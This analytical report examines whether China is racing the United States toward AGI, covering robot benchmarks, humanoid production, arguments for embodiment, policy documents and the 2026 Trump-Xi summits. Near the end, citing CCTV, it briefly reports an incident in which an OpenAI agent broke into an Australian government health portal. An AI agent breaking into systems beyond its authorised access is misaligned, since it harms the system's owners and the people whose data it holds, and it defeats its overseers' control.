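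The overall leader, AMP1, succeeded in 2,579 of 3,000 attempts, or 86.0%, but the leaderboard doesn't list its developer's country. Some of the American models in the table are not their companies' latest. Physical Intelligence, for example, has newer models than π0.5. The table is therefore weak evidence that China leads, though it shows that Chinese robot models can compete.

NVIDIA has found that models rank in roughly the same order on RoboLab as on RoboArena, which uses real robots. This supports RoboLab's rankings more than its percentages, since a model could keep its rank and still fail much more often on a real robot.

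*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) compares models without a fixed list of tasks. Evaluators at seven universities and research institutes ran pairs of models on real robot arms in their own labs, completing more than 600 paired trials of seven models. As on Arena, the results determine each model's rating. In June 2026, Spirit AI's Spirit v1.6 took first place with 1,924 points, ahead of NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy with 1,881, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build*. It was the first Chinese model to lead. If the scale works like a chess rating, the 43-point lead means Spirit v1.6 would be expected to win about 56% of comparisons with NVIDIA's model.

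Soon afterwards, RoboArena's maintainers reported evidence of manipulation. In *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*, Pertsch (2026) said they had changed their procedures but did not name a team. The robotics blog itcanthink, in *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, explains that some teams volunteered as evaluators but often did not complete their assigned comparisons. The leaderboard now marks models with few results, including Spirit's. RoboArena also tests only one type of arm on a table, so even a secure first place would be weak evidence of how well a humanoid would perform in a kitchen.

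General-purpose language models have recently become serious competitors to specialised robot models. In September 2026, a team at the Chinese robot maker Galbot had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produce robot movements directly as numbers (*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*). The model followed navigation instructions 92% of the time but was less successful at manipulating objects. Working with the robot model π0.5, it succeeded on 48% of a set of gripper tasks, and a similar combination succeeded on 38.7% of tasks that also required moving around.

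It was also extremely slow. A 30-second locomotion run took 250 calls to the model, at an average of 39.86 seconds each:

$$250 \times 39.86 \approx 9{,}965 \text{ seconds}$$

or just over two and three quarter hours, and the simulator paused the physics while the model was thinking. A real robot would have fallen over during the first call.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), which appeared on a SenseTime website a month later, found unprecedented benchmark results when the model could study demonstrations and take many more steps. But it also found substantial gaps on eight real robot configurations, where demonstrations were expensive to collect and the robots couldn't make up for mistakes simply by taking longer. The paper concluded that the model had "largely crossed the threshold of embodied competence" but was not yet practical.

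Real homes are the hardest setting, and there is less evidence from them. Kadam and Parsa report that some proprietary models can clean homes they have never seen. In tests of π0.5, training data from other robots and places was important for working in new homes, while web data mainly helped with unfamiliar objects. Fortune (2026) reports that customers in Beijing can hire a cleaning robot that folds clothes, tidies shoes and changes rubbish bags, but a human cleaner comes with it. One customer called it "amazing" to watch but not very efficient, and rather big for a small house.

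### Shipments and buyers

Chinese manufacturers ship most humanoid robots. The industry shipped about 20,000 in 2025, and 95% came from Chinese manufacturers, according to BofA Global Research figures in the Reuters investigation. Barclays puts the Chinese share at about 85%, Fortune reports. The estimates may differ because analysts count different machines as humanoids, for example by including or excluding those on wheels.

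Individual companies still sell few humanoids. Unitree is the second-largest producer. UBTech, which supplied the Liuzhou training centre, shipped 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025. Deep Robotics, better known for four-legged robots, sold four humanoids in two years. Tesla does not yet sell its Optimus humanoid to the public. Tesla's target price is about $20,000, but Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the parts alone for an earlier version would cost $50,000 to $60,000 at low volume.

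In July 2026, an official at China's industry ministry said the country expected to build more than 100,000 humanoids that year. A factory that opened in Liuzhou in September can make 10,000 a year, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026). Its annual capacity equals half of all humanoid shipments in 2025.

Much of the demand for humanoid robots comes from the Chinese state. Governments in China spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related items in the first half of 2026, up from $62 million a year earlier. They buy robots for training centres and demonstration projects, among other uses. The power utility State Grid plans to spend $1 billion on humanoids, two-armed robots and robot dogs to inspect and maintain the grid. Other customers rent dancing robots for promotional events at $440 to $600 a day, down from about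 $1,500 in 2025.

These purchases fall well short of the planned production. A full-size Kuavo humanoid from Leju Robotics sold for about $46,000 on average in 2025. At that price, the half-year total of $230 million would buy only 5,000 robots, even if all of it went to humanoids. A full year of purchases at that rate would cover about a tenth of the 100,000 humanoids planned. Smaller models cost less, so the real share could be higher, but private buyers would still have to buy most of the output.

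Humanoids are also a small part of China's robot industry. China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, 54% of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Nearly all of these are arms and similar machines that weld, paint or move parts. People's Daily Online's *From functional to indispensable* (2026) reports that China's exports of industrial robots exceeded its imports for the first time in 2025. These figures are good evidence of manufacturing strength but almost no evidence of how well humanoids work.

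### Work in factories and shops

Measurements of the robots' factory productivity are scarce and disagree. One staff member at the Liuzhou centre told Reuters that the robots complete simple tasks at 20% of a person's speed or output, and thought they might catch up in two to three years. Humanoid Guide's *Inside China's largest humanoid robot training centre* puts robots from another centre at about 70% of a skilled worker's efficiency at handling boxes and sorting parts. The lower figure is more credible, since the staff member had no reason to understate it and the reporters watched a robot struggle with crates. Neither figure comes from a published trial with a stated number of hours.

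A robot can make up for slowness by working around the clock. In 24 hours, a robot working at 20% of human speed would do 60% of the work a person does in an eight-hour shift, while one working at 70% would do just over two shifts' work. The two estimates lead to opposite conclusions about whether a humanoid could replace a worker, even before counting charging, repairs and the people who deal with its mistakes.

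Humanoids also compete with ordinary industrial robots. Geely tested UBTech's humanoids at its Zeekr car factory in Ningbo, but told Reuters that robotic arms and automated vehicles still do all the key tasks on the line. Xiaomi has automated 91% of assembly at its Beijing car plant and is training humanoids for remaining jobs such as installing nuts. A Spirit AI humanoid has been doing final tests on battery packs at a CATL battery plant since December 2025, according to Caixin Global.

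Pharmacy work is one of the clearest commercial uses of humanoid robots so far. In more than two dozen Chinese cities, a Galbot robot on a wheeled base takes medicines from the shelves when an online order arrives. Each item takes about a minute, and Galbot reports a success rate above 95%. The shop may stock more than 5,000 products, but the shelves and the task stay the same, which makes the work far easier than tidying a stranger's home. Longer jobs would need a success rate higher than 95%, because a robot that completed each step 95% of the time would finish a ten-step chore without an error only about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}$).

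Tang Wenbin, who runs the Chinese robotics company Yuanli Lingji, told an industry panel in March that the robots' "IQ is too low". "A lot of what we see is dancing disguised as working," Tang said.

### Brains and bodies

People often say, as the BBC did in 2026, that the United States leads in robots' "brains" and China in their "bodies". The claim about bodies is well supported. China makes nearly all humanoid robots, and after a robot summit in Silicon Valley in December 2025, *Silicon Valley summit offers rare insight into humanoid robots* (O'Brien, 2025) judged China the clear winner. A manager at a South Korean manufacturer told Reuters that almost all the teams at RoboCup 2026, a robot football tournament in South Korea, used Chinese robots.

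The part about brains fits what Chinese companies say about themselves. In November 2026, Reuters reported that American companies lead in "some advanced robot AI systems" (The Business Times, *China's robot makers have mastered the moves*, 2026). The report was based on interviews with analysts and with founders and executives at five Chinese robotics firms. In the same report, Spirit AI's co-founder Gao Yang called the robot's brain "the weakest link". That July, *China's robot firms' lament* (Chen, 2026) had described Chinese companies as short of both data and a good brain.

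Gao sells software for robots, and so has a commercial interest in this diagnosis. Investors seem to agree with it. Chinese embodied AI companies raised 93.5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier, and a growing share is going to firms that specialise in this software.

However, Chinese robot models that are too weak for factory work are not necessarily weaker than American ones. Experts at a Beijing conference in August estimated that embodied AI as a whole was at least five years behind language models, according to Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Lags LLMs by at Least Five Years, Experts Say* (2026). On public robot tests, Chinese models have matched or beaten some American ones. According to the blog itcanthink, there was no clear winner and anyone could still win.

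The American advantage is clearer in the technology that humanoid robots rely on. China's humanoid makers depend on NVIDIA's chips and software, according to *Embodied AI*, a report by MERICS, a German think tank that studies China. Chinese researchers also chose an American model, GPT-6 Astra, to test how well a general-purpose system could control a robot. If such systems become fast enough to run robots directly, the American lead in language models would carry over to robots.

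China's lead in robot hardware could also help it improve the software, because more robots at work can record more data. In July 2026 the United States banned imports of new Chinese humanoids, so American companies with good robot software will have to build their own robots or buy them from the few manufacturers outside China.

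## Whether robots are evidence of general intelligence

A humanoid that runs 100 metres in 8.64 seconds is evidence of good motors and control software. It is evidence about AGI only if a further argument connects bodies to intelligence. Many Chinese AI scientists accept such an argument, and it deserves more attention than the races do.

### The argument for embodiment

A child learns what "heavy", "behind" and "about to fall" mean by lifting things, walking around them and dropping them, and sees each mistake immediately. A language model learns the same words from people's second-hand and incomplete written record. Max Riesenhuber, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, told Hannas and colleagues that a language model's words "are not grounded in experiences of the real world", so it has to infer their meaning from other words. If general intelligence comes from acting in the world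 and getting feedback, systems that learn only from records will eventually reach a limit, and progress in embodied AI is progress toward AGI.

*Research Progress on Embodied Intelligent Robots*, a 2026 Chinese survey by Xu, Guo and colleagues, traces this idea to the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that people understand the world through bodies that are already part of it. In 2023, a group of researchers including the deep-learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun used the idea to argue that matching the perception and movement of animals would be most of the work of building general AI, and that the step from there to human-level intelligence would be considerably smaller.

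Hannas and colleagues list several theoretical advantages of embodiment. A robot should invent fewer facts, because its senses would contradict them, and it could learn social skills by dealing with people. It has the whole world to collect data from, and robots on a network could share what each has learned. In practice, recording usable data has been slow.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the need for interaction to the need for robots. Hannas and colleagues note that Chinese researchers use "embodiment" for virtual settings as well as physical ones. A language model also gets feedback when it runs a program it has written and reads the error message, or when it works out the rules of an unfamiliar game. If interaction is what matters, software agents may benefit from it as much as humanoid robots do. Robots are essential only for what a computer cannot simulate well enough,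 and nobody knows how much of general intelligence depends on that.

### The CSET study

The study by Hannas and colleagues, *China's Embodied AI*, makes the fullest case that China sees robots as a path to AGI. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published it in December 2025. Its lead author was formerly the CIA's senior expert on open Chinese sources, and it draws on policy documents, conference programmes, scientists' statements and two databases of academic papers. These are the main events in its timeline:

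| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Beijing's city government names embodied intelligence among the new paths to explore in its measures on AGI |
| July 2023 | The World Artificial Intelligence Conference takes up embodiment as a major theme |
| November 2023 | The industry ministry's guidance on humanoids puts a robot "brain" based on large AI models first among key technologies; Beijing opens the centre that later builds Tiangong Ultra |
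| March 2024 | Shanghai hosts the first China Embodied AI Conference |
| April 2024 | Beijing's Haidian District publishes a three-year plan for embodied AI |
| October 2024 | A guide to grading embodied intelligence appears, with AGI as its last stage |
| February 2025 | Beijing plans to deploy some 10,000 robots by 2027 and build an industrial cluster worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion) |
| March 2025 | Premier Li Qiang's annual work report includes embodied intelligence for the first time; the second national conference calls it an important technical path to AGI |
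| August 2025 | Shanghai adopts an industry plan that runs to 2028 |
| October 2025 | The Communist Party's Central Committee selects embodied intelligence for accelerated development |

The timeline is good evidence of official support for embodied AI, but weaker evidence of the reasons for it. The Beijing municipal government's February 2025 plan, *北京具身智能科技创新与产业培育行动计划（2025-2027年）*, opens by calling embodied intelligence an important technical path to AGI, but its numerical targets are mostly for numbers of companies, products and robots. MERICS (2026) lists growth and economic and military power among the benefits Chinese policymakers see, and includes AGI with "possibly" in brackets.

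The scientists link embodiment to AGI more directly. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University argued in 2025 that human intelligence depends on learning through interaction with the physical environment as well as on thinking, and that embodiment will raise AI to AGI. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, said in 2023 that "embodied AGI is the next step of large language models". Huang Tiejun, founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, thinks AGI can come from integrating large models with the physical world, but he names this as one of three paths, alongside models trained on big data and emulation of the brain.

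These statements come from people who favour embodiment. Hannas and colleagues present them as a broad consensus, but their study does not survey Chinese AI researchers in general. Some supporters of embodiment also give language models a large role. In *Embodied Intelligence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) call embodiment one of the key paths to AI's goals and credit large language models with speeding it up. Better robots may therefore result from progress in language models, and counting both as separate evidence of approaching AGI would then count the same progress twice.

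The study also counts papers on embodied AI from Chinese institutions between January 2022 and September 2025. The number rose briefly in early 2023, began a sustained climb soon afterwards and spiked in the second quarter of 2025. Tsinghua University published the most, with 43, followed by Peking University with 26. The top 12 institutions together published at most 199 papers, or about 53 a year, which is not many for what the study calls "a sustained national effort". The search probably missed robotics papers that do not use the term "embodied AI". The study has no figures for other countries, so it cannot show whether China does more of this research than the United States.

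Hannas and colleagues write that embodiment "will not lead automatically to AGI" and that the research may only produce more useful robots. They say it is hard to tell from outside how well Chinese robots transfer skills from simulation to the real world, and they recommend that the United States and its allies test China's claims against benchmarks. The study is therefore good evidence of what Chinese officials and scientists believe, but it does not measure how close any robot is to general intelligence.

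### The G1 to G5 scale

The grading guide of October 2024 divides embodied intelligence into five levels. A G1 system follows preset rules or uses simple perception in limited settings. At G2 and G3, systems combine several senses, adapt to changes and keep learning from data. Xu and colleagues place general intelligence at G4 and G5, where systems make autonomous decisions and perform complex tasks. Hannas and colleagues equate only G5 with AGI.

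The guide is a group standard, a voluntary kind issued by Chinese associations, in this case the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association. Hannas and colleagues instead attribute it to China's National Library of Standards, which makes it sound like national policy. A robot innovation centre in Shanghai unveiled the guide with leading companies, as Li reported at the time in *Shanghai takes national lead in humanoid robots*. Xu and colleagues found in mid-2026 that the national standard for grading embodied intelligence was still in preparation.

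The scale has AGI as its top level by assumption, so it is not evidence that robots are on the way to AGI. One could also put AGI at the top of a scale for chess programs. The levels are not evenly spaced either, so a robot at G3 might be two years from G5 or fifty. Xing Boyang of the Shanghai centre said that deciding how to divide G1 to G5 was one of the more complicated parts of the work, according to Tongji University's *How Pudong Can Further Strengthen the Standardized Layout of Humanoid Robots* (2025).

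Standard tests would make such grades more meaningful, and China has begun to write them. Its first industry standard for benchmark testing of embodied AI took effect in June 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Landmark Yardstick for Embodied AI Released* (2026). The Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation's *Specification of Visual Cognitive Ability Test of Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) followed in September. This Beijing standard is for testing the visual cognition of AGI in a home.

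### Objections to robots as evidence

Running and dancing are narrow skills, and engineers did much of the work of improving Tiangong Ultra's sprint. The robot used a different motion-control program in each of its 100-metre races, and its engineers refined the software between races, sometimes overnight, according to Open Magazine's *What's next for TianGong Ultra, the Chinese robot that outran Usain Bolt?* (2026). A generally intelligent runner would have worked out some of those improvements on its own.

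The robots were much slower when they had to take account of their surroundings. At the same games, the winning team in the 400-metre obstacle race used technology from Tiangong Ultra's developer and finished in 4 minutes 11.44 seconds (Zhang and Chen, 2026, *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability*). That is about 1.6 metres per second, a seventh of the sprint's average speed. Obstacles also slow human runners, but usually not to a walking pace.

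Another objection is that a human-like body makes people imagine a human-like mind. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box, and nearly all the viewers described even these shapes as characters with motives. Reports from the Beijing games also describe robots in human terms. Zhang and Chen mention a robot's viral "shy face-covering" run. Xinhua's *Programmed to win, built to push the limits* (2026) describes robots collapsing after the sprint final because "the effort took its toll", with some leaving on stretchers. Electric motors do not get tired the way muscles do, and a biomechanics expert quoted in AsiaOne's *China's record robotic strides show the limits of human speed* (2026) said Tiangong could have kept going.

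The mistake is understandable, because seeing one ability in a person is good evidence of others. Someone who can sprint can almost certainly also open a door, recognise a friend and follow a request. A robot may have been trained separately for each ability, so seeing one is not enough to infer the others.

Moravec's paradox explains why robots' most impressive feats are often the least informative about general intelligence. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make a computer match adults at intelligence tests or checkers than to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution, which had hundreds of millions of years to refine the senses and movement but very little time to work on abstract reasoning. The older skills feel effortless to people but require enormous computation. Folding a shirt is harder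 for a robot than running a race as Tiangong Ultra does, even though almost anyone can fold a shirt.

The paradox also bears on the 2023 prediction about animals. Models without bodies started proving famous theorems while robots still struggled with crates, although one might expect reasoning to come soon after perception and movement if those are the hard part. This does not refute the view that AGI needs a body, since those models may still lack something essential. But it is strong evidence that a machine can make great progress in reasoning without animal-level motor skills.

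### Replies to the objections

Defenders of embodiment can accept the objections to sprints as evidence of general intelligence and still point to robots that handle objects in unfamiliar places. A stranger's kitchen is like a held-out test, because no developer has trained a robot on its particular drawers, lighting and dirty dishes. Much of the work there is cognitive, so success would be relevant even to definitions of AGI that exclude physical skill.

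Models without bodies also tend to fail where the argument for embodiment predicts. On Humanity's First Exam, for example, most of their errors were visual. Practice with real objects might fix this, but so might more training on pictures.

Robots matter directly for definitions of general intelligence that include physical tasks. On Wang and Sun's scale of embodied AGI, which Xu and colleagues summarise, a level 1 robot does a single task reliably, a level 2 robot does tasks with several steps, and a level 3 robot does a broad range of tasks under varying conditions. A level 4 robot can handle a wide range of tasks it has never seen. Sprinting is level 1 at best. A robot that tidies a room on request reaches level 2, and one that could do this in any home, with any reasonable request, would reach level 3 or 4.

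In a Chinese proposal, *Human Intelligence-Inspired Testing for the Developmental Stages of Artificial General Intelligence*, Peng, He and colleagues (2026) would first compare an AI's basic cognitive abilities with those of children of various ages, then test how well it learns a specialised field, and only then test how well it copes with real environments. The large models they tested were still well behind children at the first stage. Under this scheme, physical competence without the earlier stages would not count as general intelligence.

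### When a robot result counts as evidence

A result is evidence of general ability to the extent that a general system would produce it and a narrow one would not. If $E$ is the result and $G$ is the hypothesis that the robot's abilities are general, observing $E$ multiplies the odds of $G$ by

$$\frac{P(E \mid G)}{P(E \mid \text{not } G)}$$

Suppose a general robot would tidy an unfamiliar living room nine times out of ten, and a narrow one only one time in ten. A single success then multiplies the odds that the robot is general by nine. If a person secretly controls the robot, both kinds would succeed nine times out of ten, so a success doesn't change the odds. A fast sprint also barely changes them, because a narrow running program is at least as likely to produce it as a general intelligence is.

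Five conditions keep the bottom of the fraction small:

1. The task is unrehearsed. Otherwise the robot may be replaying movements that its engineers tuned for the occasion.
2. The place is unfamiliar, so the robot cannot rely on a stored map or on objects it has practised with.
3. Nobody controls the robot remotely, since the intelligence on display could then be the operator's.
4. The developer publishes the failure rate, including every attempt. A robot that succeeds only 10% of the time has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts ($1 - 0.9^{20}$), and one success is enough for a video.
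5. One system does many tasks without engineers changing its software in between. Ten narrow programs in one body are still narrow.

### A sprint and a household trial

The second World Humanoid Robot Games, where Tiangong Ultra ran its sprints, also included 21 contests based on workplaces and homes, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (2026). In the household event, 38 teams competed in a smart apartment in Beijing. *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (Tao, 2026) reports that a robot could earn 75 points for tidying the living room, 100 for folding clothes and 125 for washing and hanging laundry. The rules also required it to stop at an unscheduled moment, take in a parcel and go back to its chores.

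| Condition | 100-metre sprint | Household chores |
|---|---|---|
| Unrehearsed task | No | Partly, because of the parcel |
| Unfamiliar place | No, a flat track | Partly, if teams had not practised in the apartment |
| No remote operator | Unclear | Only for runs without human intervention |
| Published failure rate | No, a record is a best result | Only if the organisers publish every team's results |
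| One system for many tasks | No, a different program for each race | Possibly, across three chores and a parcel |

The sprint clearly fails four of the conditions. The remaining one is uncertain because Xinhua reports that all track events required full autonomy "except for the 100-meter and 400-meter hurdles", which could exempt either the 100-metre sprint or a 100-metre hurdles race. Xinhua also reports that the robot steered without relying on track markings, but even an autonomous sprint would be weak evidence of general ability. AsiaOne reports that Tiangong Ultra stood still for almost a second in its first record run, apparently because it had not registered the starting signal. The robot still beat Bolt's time despite this failure of perception.

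The household event is a much better test, but winning it would not be enough, because one would also have to know whether the winning run was autonomous or remote-controlled. If a person intervened, the judges treated the whole run as remote control and halved its weight. A flawless remote-controlled run would therefore be worth 150 points and beat an autonomous run that earned 149.

Some of the other contests were less predictable. *23 humanoid robot teams compete in firefighting missions at 2nd WHRG* (Sun, 2026) reports that robots in the firefighting event had to find hazardous materials in random positions and shut off three randomly chosen valves. *半小时内搬行李、补货、理床铺，机器人在酒店场景赛里“预上岗”* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the hotel event took place in a working hotel, where one contestant found the narrow corridors very different from a purpose-built set. One robot, TianYi 2.0, entered all the workplace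 and home contests. If it used the same software throughout, that would be better evidence of generality than any single medal, but its developer could have loaded a different program for each event.

A trial that met all five conditions would be fairly simple to organise. A developer could send one robot, with its software frozen, to 20 homes it had never seen, let the residents choose the chores on the day and publish every attempt. If it succeeded in all 20, its true success rate in similar homes would probably be above 86%, since a robot with a lower rate would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect record ($0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$). That would be strong evidence of general perception, planning and handling of objects, but not of the ability to learn an office job or follow a difficult argument.

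## What the two countries are trying to build

The heads of leading laboratories in both countries say they want to build AGI, but neither government has organised its AI policy around that goal. When people disagree about whether China is racing to AGI, it is therefore often because some are talking about its laboratories and others about its government.

Official plans and company statements are evidence of intentions and priorities, especially when backed by funding. They don't show that AGI is near, because people can adopt a goal decades before they can achieve it. DeepMind's founders set out to build AGI in 2010 and OpenAI's in 2015, when the best systems could label photographs and play simple video games. A plan that omits AGI doesn't show that it is far away either, because a company outside the plan could build it while the government subsidised narrower uses of AI, such as hospital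 software.

### The case that Beijing has other priorities

Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that "the goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI." He argued that Beijing wants to use AI to improve a wide range of industries and services. His main evidence is national programmes such as AI Plus, which promotes AI in manufacturing, healthcare, drug discovery, scientific research, education and government services.

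China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the AI Plus guidelines in August 2025. Their main numerical targets are adoption rates for applications such as smart devices and AI agents, which should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China could probably meet both targets with models a year or two behind the frontier, so an official judged on them has little reason to care about AGI.

The Brookings account of China's "multiple AI races" names three: efficiency, adoption and physical integration. Chinese laboratories pursue efficiency partly through quantization, which stores a model's parameters as less precise numbers. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, but only half a terabyte at 4 bits:

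$$10^{12} \times \frac{16}{8} = 2 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes} \qquad 10^{12} \times \frac{4}{8} = 5 \times 10^{11} \text{ bytes}$$

The smaller version needs far fewer chips to run. In the adoption race, Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Physical integration covers robotaxis, robots, and phones that order food or book tickets by operating other apps. Chan says embodied AI is a key target for a new $138 billion state venture fund.

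The efficiency race is weak evidence against an interest in AGI, because a laboratory that wanted AGI but was short of chips would also try to get more out of each one. Chan and Brookings both attribute China's approach partly to this shortage, so Beijing's priorities might change if the shortage ended. Adoption and physical integration are better evidence, since a laboratory interested only in AGI would have little reason to put a voice assistant in a car.

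Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also plan to spend, on average, about nine times as much a year as Alibaba. They plan to spend a total of $650 billion in 2026, or about $162 billion each, while Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Not all of this spending is meant for AGI, because the same data centres serve ordinary customers. The Chinese programme that Chan compares to the Manhattan Project is for making semiconductors.

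Chan's testimony and the Brookings commentary share so many arguments and examples that they should count as one piece of evidence. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* stages a debate between a believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a sceptic. The sceptic has the stronger case on government policy, mainly because China has no central AGI project and its officials talk about industrial automation more often than AGI. The believer's best argument is that DeepSeek's success led to high-level meetings and new investment.

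### Chinese companies and cities that name AGI

In *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), Chan wrote that Beijing "seems not to care" about a race to AGI, but that Chinese technology leaders and researchers discuss AGI openly. Brookings names DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba chief executive Eddie Wu as exceptions to a general lack of interest.

At Alibaba's cloud conference in September 2025, Wu went further than most American executives had, calling AGI a certainty and only a starting point, with a superintelligence that can improve itself as the final goal. Alibaba rents out computing power, so it gains if customers expect to need much more of it. Liang said in a 2024 interview that DeepSeek's goal was AGI. His statement is more convincing evidence of intent, because DeepSeek was then giving its best models away and showed little interest in consumer products. Moonshot's founder,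 Yang Zhilin, has also described AGI as his company's aim, and Z.ai presents itself as a laboratory working towards it.

These four companies are a small minority of China's AI industry, so "exceptions" is a fair description of their number. It is less fair as a description of their capability, because they built many of the Chinese models that have come closest to the American frontier. Brookings is therefore a better guide to what most Chinese AI businesses do than to what China's strongest developers are aiming at, where these four deserve more weight.

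Some local governments use the term too. Beijing's city government uses it in its 2023 measures on AGI and its 2025 robot plan. CSET's *Wuhan’s AI Development* has a section on the city's "AGI initiatives", which expose AI to real-world challenges and, in CSET's view, support "China's march to general AI". Wuhan's computing centres were projected to reach 30 exaflops in 2025. But Chinese cities compete for companies and investment, so they probably have an incentive to describe ordinary industrial policy as ambitiously as they can. Their programmes are therefore weak evidence of a national goal, although they are good evidence of what each city will fund.

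### General-purpose AI or AGI

The usual Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能 (*tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng*). The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and the first two mean "general" in the sense of working everywhere, as in a universal adapter. Chinese therefore often uses this term for two things that English names separately: a future machine with the full range of human abilities, and general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that can already do many kinds of tasks.

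The ambiguity affects one of the most cited signs of official Chinese interest in AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能, which English reports generally translated as AGI. "General-purpose AI" fits at least as well, because the meeting took place five months after the release of ChatGPT, when Chinese officials were mainly concerned with catching up on large language models.

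Substituting "general-purpose models" for 通用人工智能 can show which meaning a document intends. The substitution makes sense in Beijing's 2023 measures, where a heading about building "large models and other 通用人工智能 technologies" treats large models, which already existed, as an example of the category. It doesn't make sense in the city's 2025 robot plan, which calls embodied intelligence a technical path *to* 通用人工智能. General-purpose models were already on sale and no longer needed a path, so the 2025 plan must mean AGI.

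The same city government has used the phrase in both senses, so a count of Chinese documents containing it would overstate official interest in AGI. The ambiguity is much less of a problem for the companies, because Liang and Wu have used the English abbreviation AGI. Describing AGI as the stage before a self-improving superintelligence also would not fit an existing chatbot.

### American companies and the federal government

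In its charter, OpenAI commits to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It also promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first, which suggests that it expected a race. OpenAI's April 2026 principles give AGI less prominence. Google DeepMind has pursued AGI since its founding. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI", but what he describes would meet most definitions of AGI. Meta named its main research group Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025.

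The federal government's published aims are different. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 did not mention AGI. It set the goal of global dominance in technology and covered areas including data centres, exports and the use of AI in government. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. A year later the White House compared its Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but that programme aims to speed up scientific research with AI. Scientific research is also one of the fields AI Plus covers.

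The Pentagon's aims are mostly practical too. Early in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy for an "AI-first" fighting force that would use AI in training, intelligence analysis and combat systems, according to *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster, CCTV.

American companies have helped to shape what officials mean by a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Palantir and Scale AI cited China when they pushed for more military spending on AI. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won lucrative government contracts. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that the country that integrated new technology into warfare most quickly and effectively would win. His argument was about adoption, which Brookings treats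 as a Chinese priority.

The distance between companies and government is therefore similar in the two countries. But American companies have far more money to spend on their ambitions, and people who advise Washington argue about AGI much more than people who advise Beijing seem to, at least in public.

### The summits of September and November 2026

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. He and Donald Trump agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) both describe the White House account of the agreement. That account closely matches the list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), except that the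 two use different names for the technology.

| | White House | China's list |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Agreement to use the term "super intelligence" | Yes | Not mentioned |

Trump explained the new name, "super intelligence", to the United Nations on 22 September. He said the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake and it is not fake", according to Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*. "Superintelligence" already meant an intelligence that surpasses human abilities, and Walker found it unclear whether Trump meant that. A week later, Trump signed an executive order requiring the US government to use "super intelligence" in place of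 "artificial intelligence", CCTV reported.

The new name therefore does not indicate how capable AI is. Taken literally, the order applies to a program that sorts post as much as to GPT-6 Astra. The number of references to superintelligence in American documents will rise sharply after September 2026 even if nothing else has changed. This problem is similar to the one with 通用人工智能, but worse.

Beijing does not seem to have adopted the term "superintelligence". Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. In Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the meeting, Trump proposes cooperation on 超级智能 ("superintelligence"), while Xi asks both countries to keep 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence") under human control at all times.

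Xi had made the same request in September, when he described it as a responsibility of the world's two largest AI powers, according to Moneycontrol. In effect, he endorsed the first part of the claim, that the two countries lead. Trump gives China less credit, saying "We are leading China by a lot" in a clip from Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*.

Existing AI systems are reason enough to call for human control, even without the prospect of superintelligence. CCTV's report on the September summit describes two incidents that did not require anything close to AGI. In one, the US military prepared to board a merchant ship because an AI-assisted intelligence report had misidentified its cargo. In the other, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal.

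After the November meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions", according to The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). Xinhua's account does not mention military decisions. Xi and Joe Biden had already agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

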